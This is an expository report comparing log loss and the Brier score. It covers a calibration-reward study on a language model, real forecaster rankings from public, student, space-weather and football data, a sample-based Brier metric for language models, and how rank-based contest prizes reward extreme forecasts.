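Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, compared a Brier reward with a log-type reward that passes this test. They derived each reward as a weighted average over decision thresholds. At each threshold t, a user accepts the answer if the stated confidence is at least t and otherwise treats it as "I don't know". The Brier weights give the correctness reward minus the Brier score. The log-loss weights, with the extremes cut off, give a rescaled log reward that is 0 for both right and wrong answers at the lowest allowed confidence.

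They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones.

| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.518 | 1.873 |
| Brier type | 39.5% | 0.161 | 0.527 |
| Log type | 36.4% | 0.179 | 0.722 |

Both rewards greatly improved the stated confidence without lowering accuracy, so a log reward built this way need not make the model give up. The Brier version did better on both the Brier score and log loss. But Wu and colleagues trained the log version with GRPO, because it was more stable that way, and the rest with PPO, so the difference may come from the algorithm instead of the reward.

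PPO also trains a second network, the critic, with a squared-error loss to predict the reward an answer will earn. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction as the confidence for a model rewarded only for correctness. This gave a Brier score of 0.141 and a log loss of 0.436, better than either stated confidence. On factual questions, which were unlike anything in its training, the critic's Brier score was 0.525, much worse than the 0.341 for the confidence stated by the Brier-trained model.

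## How often log loss and the Brier score rank real forecasters differently

Researchers have used both log loss and the Brier score to rank past forecasts by members of the public, students, space-weather agencies and language models. These comparisons show how often the two rankings differ and by how much. They can't show that a training loss caused the difference, because the forecasters also differed in what they knew and how they worked, and many were people who had never been trained on a loss.

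The results range from almost perfect agreement to almost none, and a handful of confident forecasts that failed can make much of the difference.

### Ten people and 21 world events

The largest disagreement is in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013). They used forecasts from a website where members of the public gave probabilities for events such as a change of national leader or a new conflict. More than 1,000 people had forecast over 200 questions between them, but everyone chose which questions to answer. Merkle and Steyvers selected ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions.

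| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier rank | Log loss | Log-loss rank | Failed certainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.61 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.78 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 1.08 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.58 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 7 | 0.99 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 8 | 0.70 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 9 | 0.94 | 7 | 0 |
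| 10 | 0.31 | 10 | 0.87 | 6 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The two scores put 21 of the 45 pairs of forecasters in opposite orders. Forecaster 1 falls from third place on the Brier score to last on log loss, and four others each move four places.

The last column counts forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 that turned out wrong. The counts come from artificial forecasts, which Merkle and Steyvers published because they couldn't share the originals. The artificial forecasts give the same two rankings as the originals. All five people who made at least one wrong forecast of 0 or 1 rank worse on log loss than on the Brier score, and the five who made none rank better. Only 6 of the 210 forecasts are wrong in this way.

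To keep the log losses finite, Merkle and Steyvers coded 0 as 0.0001 and 1 as 0.9999, so each forecast that was certain and wrong adds 9.2 to a forecaster's total. In the artificial data, forecaster 1's two such forecasts make up about 82% of that person's log loss, compared with 58% of the Brier score. If we code 0 and 1 as 0.01 and 0.99 instead, each one adds 4.6. The rank correlation then rises to 0.83, forecaster 1 comes fifth on log loss, and the two scores rank only 8 of the 45 pairs of forecasters differently. Most of the disagreement in this data set therefore depends on how the researchers coded a few extreme forecasts.

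The small number of questions also matters. Under the original coding, one forecast made with certainty that turns out wrong raises the average log loss by 0.44 over 21 questions, but by only 0.009 over 1,000. A larger sample stops one unlucky forecast from deciding the ranking, though it doesn't help a forecaster who continues to make such mistakes at the same rate.

Merkle and Steyvers also compared the forecasts of 624people, who had each answered at least eight questions, with the average forecast for the same questions, and here log loss and the Brier score gave similar results. The average beat 519 people (83%) on the Brier score and just over 80% on log loss. However, it beat only 333 (53%) on a strictly proper score that put most of its weight on low probabilities. The average forecast did well when nothing changed but badly when something did, and that score penalised those failures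 most. Log loss and the Brier score both treat the two outcomes alike, which is probably why their results were similar.

### Exams, share prices and the weather

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found much closer agreement between the two scores in their rankings of students on a decision analysis course at Stanford. For each of 15 multiple-choice questions on their midterm exam, students gave a probability to each of four possible answers, and the course graded them on the logarithmic score. Bickel worked out how 1,030 students over five years would have ranked on the quadratic score, which is the Brier score for any number of options.

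The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991 for the whole exam. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, they would rank about one pair of students in 25 in opposite orders.

On single questions, the correlation ranged from 0.906 to 0.999. Switching from the logarithmic to the quadratic score would have lowered a tenth of the students by about 5% in rank on average, and by at least 21% on one question. Part of this difference could not arise in yes-or-no forecasting. With four options, the quadratic score depends on how a student divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers, while log loss ignores it. If one student gives 50% to the right answer and 50% to a single wrong one, and another gives 49% to the right answer and 17% to each of the others, the first has the better log loss (0.69 against 0.71), but the second has the better quadratic score,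 with a total squared error of 0.35 against 0.50.

On a single yes-or-no question, log loss and the Brier score always rank forecasters the same way, because both improve when a forecaster gives the actual outcome a higher probability. The rankings can differ only over several questions, when one forecaster does better on some and worse on others.

The grading may also have helped the scores agree. Students had good reason to avoid giving any answer a probability of zero, because they would get an infinitely bad mark if that answer was right. Such forecasts can matter a lot, as the world-events data show.

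Bickel also re-examined two experiments that Staël von Holstein published in 1970. In one, 72 people forecast share prices, and the rank correlation between the quadratic and logarithmic scores was 0.864 after averaging over ten sessions. In the other, 30 people forecast the weather, and the correlation was 0.876. Staël von Holstein concluded that the choice of score made essentially no difference to the rankings. But one of the 30 weather forecasters ranked 11 places higher on the quadratic score than on the logarithmic one, and another ranked nine places lower. A high correlation across a group therefore doesn't guarantee that the two scores rank a particular forecaster similarly, which matters when choosing one to hire or deploy.

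### Rare events

In the solar flare example described earlier, where a forecast with the better Brier score had an infinite log loss, flares occurred on about 30% of days. Dimitriadis and colleagues also scored 17 forecasts of stronger flares, which occurred on only 3.5% of the 431 days they studied. A forecast labelled NICT had by far the best Brier score, although it gave only probabilities of 0 or 1. The Brier score of such a forecast is the share of days on which it is wrong. NICT's log loss was infinite because it was wrong at least once.

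Most of the 17 forecasts also had a worse log loss than a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of flares. The forecast from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) did well on both scores, so a forecaster doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

The two scores are more likely to rank forecasters differently when events are rare, because most sensible forecasts are then close to 0, where the scores' weights differ most. The log loss also depends heavily on the few cases in which the event happens, which in this data set were about 15 days.

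In a contest to predict which families would face eviction, 5.9% of 1,103 families did. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared up to 169 forecasts, including nine benchmarks from the organisers. Many entries beat the benchmarks on both scores, though only slightly, while some had an infinite log loss. Which entry discriminated best between families depended on the score used to measure discrimination.

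The same paper uses a Murphy diagram to show whether a ranking could depend on the score. The diagram plots each forecaster's average loss from decisions at every threshold between 0 and 1. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no proper score can rank the first forecaster worse. NOAA's curve for the more common flares was below the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold. If the curves cross, log loss and the Brier score may disagree. This check works even for poorly calibrated forecasters, so it covers many more cases than the guarantee that requires both forecasters to be calibrated and one to have all the other's information.

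### Which wrong football forecast is better?

In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) took five pairs of forecasts from an earlier paper and worked out which forecast in each pair had the better expected score for many possible true probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. The answer often depended on the scoring rule. The table shows one of the pairs, with true probabilities chosen for this report so that log loss and the Brier score disagree. It uses the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, summed over all three outcomes.

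| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast A | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| Forecast B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Forecast A gives the away win half its true probability, and log loss penalises that heavily because the away win is the least likely result. Forecast B is exactly right about the away win but is off by 0.10 on each of the other two results. No probability here is close to 0 or 1, so the two scores can disagree even without near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong, although the gaps are then much smaller.

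Wheatcroft's main experiments instead test how quickly each score identifies the true probabilities. Wheatcroft turned bookmakers' odds for 39,343 matches into realistic probabilities, simulated results from one set, and compared that set with a similar but incorrect one. For a given number of matches, log loss picked out the true probabilities more often than the Brier score did. This fits the earlier finding that log loss uses data more efficiently when the model is right. It also means that the two scores can disagree on a small sample purely by chance, even if both would choose the same forecaster given enough matches.

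But in practice no forecaster knows the true probabilities, and a score that identifies them quickly isn't necessarily better at ranking two forecasters who are both wrong. Wheatcroft acknowledges this and largely leaves to future work which imperfect forecasts each score rates higher.

### Language models during training

In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the scores as models trained. Their new kind of language model generates several tokens at once but can't calculate how probable a given text is, so they couldn't compute its log loss.

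They could still estimate a Brier score from samples. The method draws two samples from the model, adds one point for each that matches the real text, and subtracts one point if the samples match each other. If P(y) is the probability of the real text, the average result is

2P(y) − the sum of P(x)² over all possible texts x,

which is 1 minus the Brier score summed over all the possibilities. Shao and colleagues do this for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens. They then take the geometric mean of the four results and multiply it by 100. They call the result BrierLM, and higher is better.

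To validate BrierLM, they computed it and log loss for conventional language models at many checkpoints (versions saved during training). The rank correlation was −0.991, and the ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was −0.966. Both are negative because a better model has a higher BrierLM and a lower log loss.

This correlation is good evidence that the two scores improve together during training. However, the early checkpoints of a language model are bad at almost everything and the later ones are much better, so any two reasonable measures would probably correlate strongly across them. The correlation is weaker evidence about how the scores compare models of similar quality, such as the last few checkpoints of a run, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

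Log loss and BrierLM may agree closely over a training run but still rank models of different kinds differently. For example, a model that can never produce certain rare words would have an infinite log loss if one of them appeared in the test text, but its BrierLM would hardly change. Shao and colleagues couldn't check their own new models for this kind of disagreement because they could compute BrierLM for them but not log loss.

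For someone who trains on log loss but is scored on Brier, these checkpoints are still a closer comparison than the ten people on the forecasting website. Two versions of one model tend to share most of their errors, while two people may make errors on completely different questions.

### Contests and their prizes

Forecasting contests don't all use the same score. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Kaggle's annual contest to forecast US college basketball tournaments switched from log loss to the Brier score in 2023, according to *Model Deep Dive*, a page by an entrant who kept the same model.

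Neither score encourages honest forecasts if only the top-ranked forecaster wins a prize. Bickel points out that the usual scores are no longer proper for a forecaster who cares about rank.

Suppose 400 entrants are tied before the final and all believe that the favourite has a 60% chance of winning. If they all forecast 60%, they stay tied. If one forecasts 100% instead, that entrant has a 60% chance of finishing alone in first place. Doing so raises the entrant's expected Brier score for that game from 0.24 to 0.40 and makes their expected log loss infinite. But for an entrant who wants only the first prize, an infinite loss is no worse than narrowly missing it.

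The real contest is close to this example. *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) reports that the first one, in 2014, drew more than 400 entries for a $15,000 prize. A blog post, *wisdom of week 20* (2017), quotes an interview with a winner from the years when Kaggle still used log loss. The winner had simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times to find the best forecasts to submit. Submitting honest probabilities would have given an estimated 15% chance of finishing in the top five, and submitting a pair of entries designed for the contest raised that estimate to 25%. Some of that gain came from having two entries.

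A contest's final ranking therefore reflects how much risk people took as well as how well they forecast, and luck can easily decide which gamble wins over the 63 games of a single tournament. Copying the winner's training loss would be a poor way to choose a loss for a model that has to do well on average.
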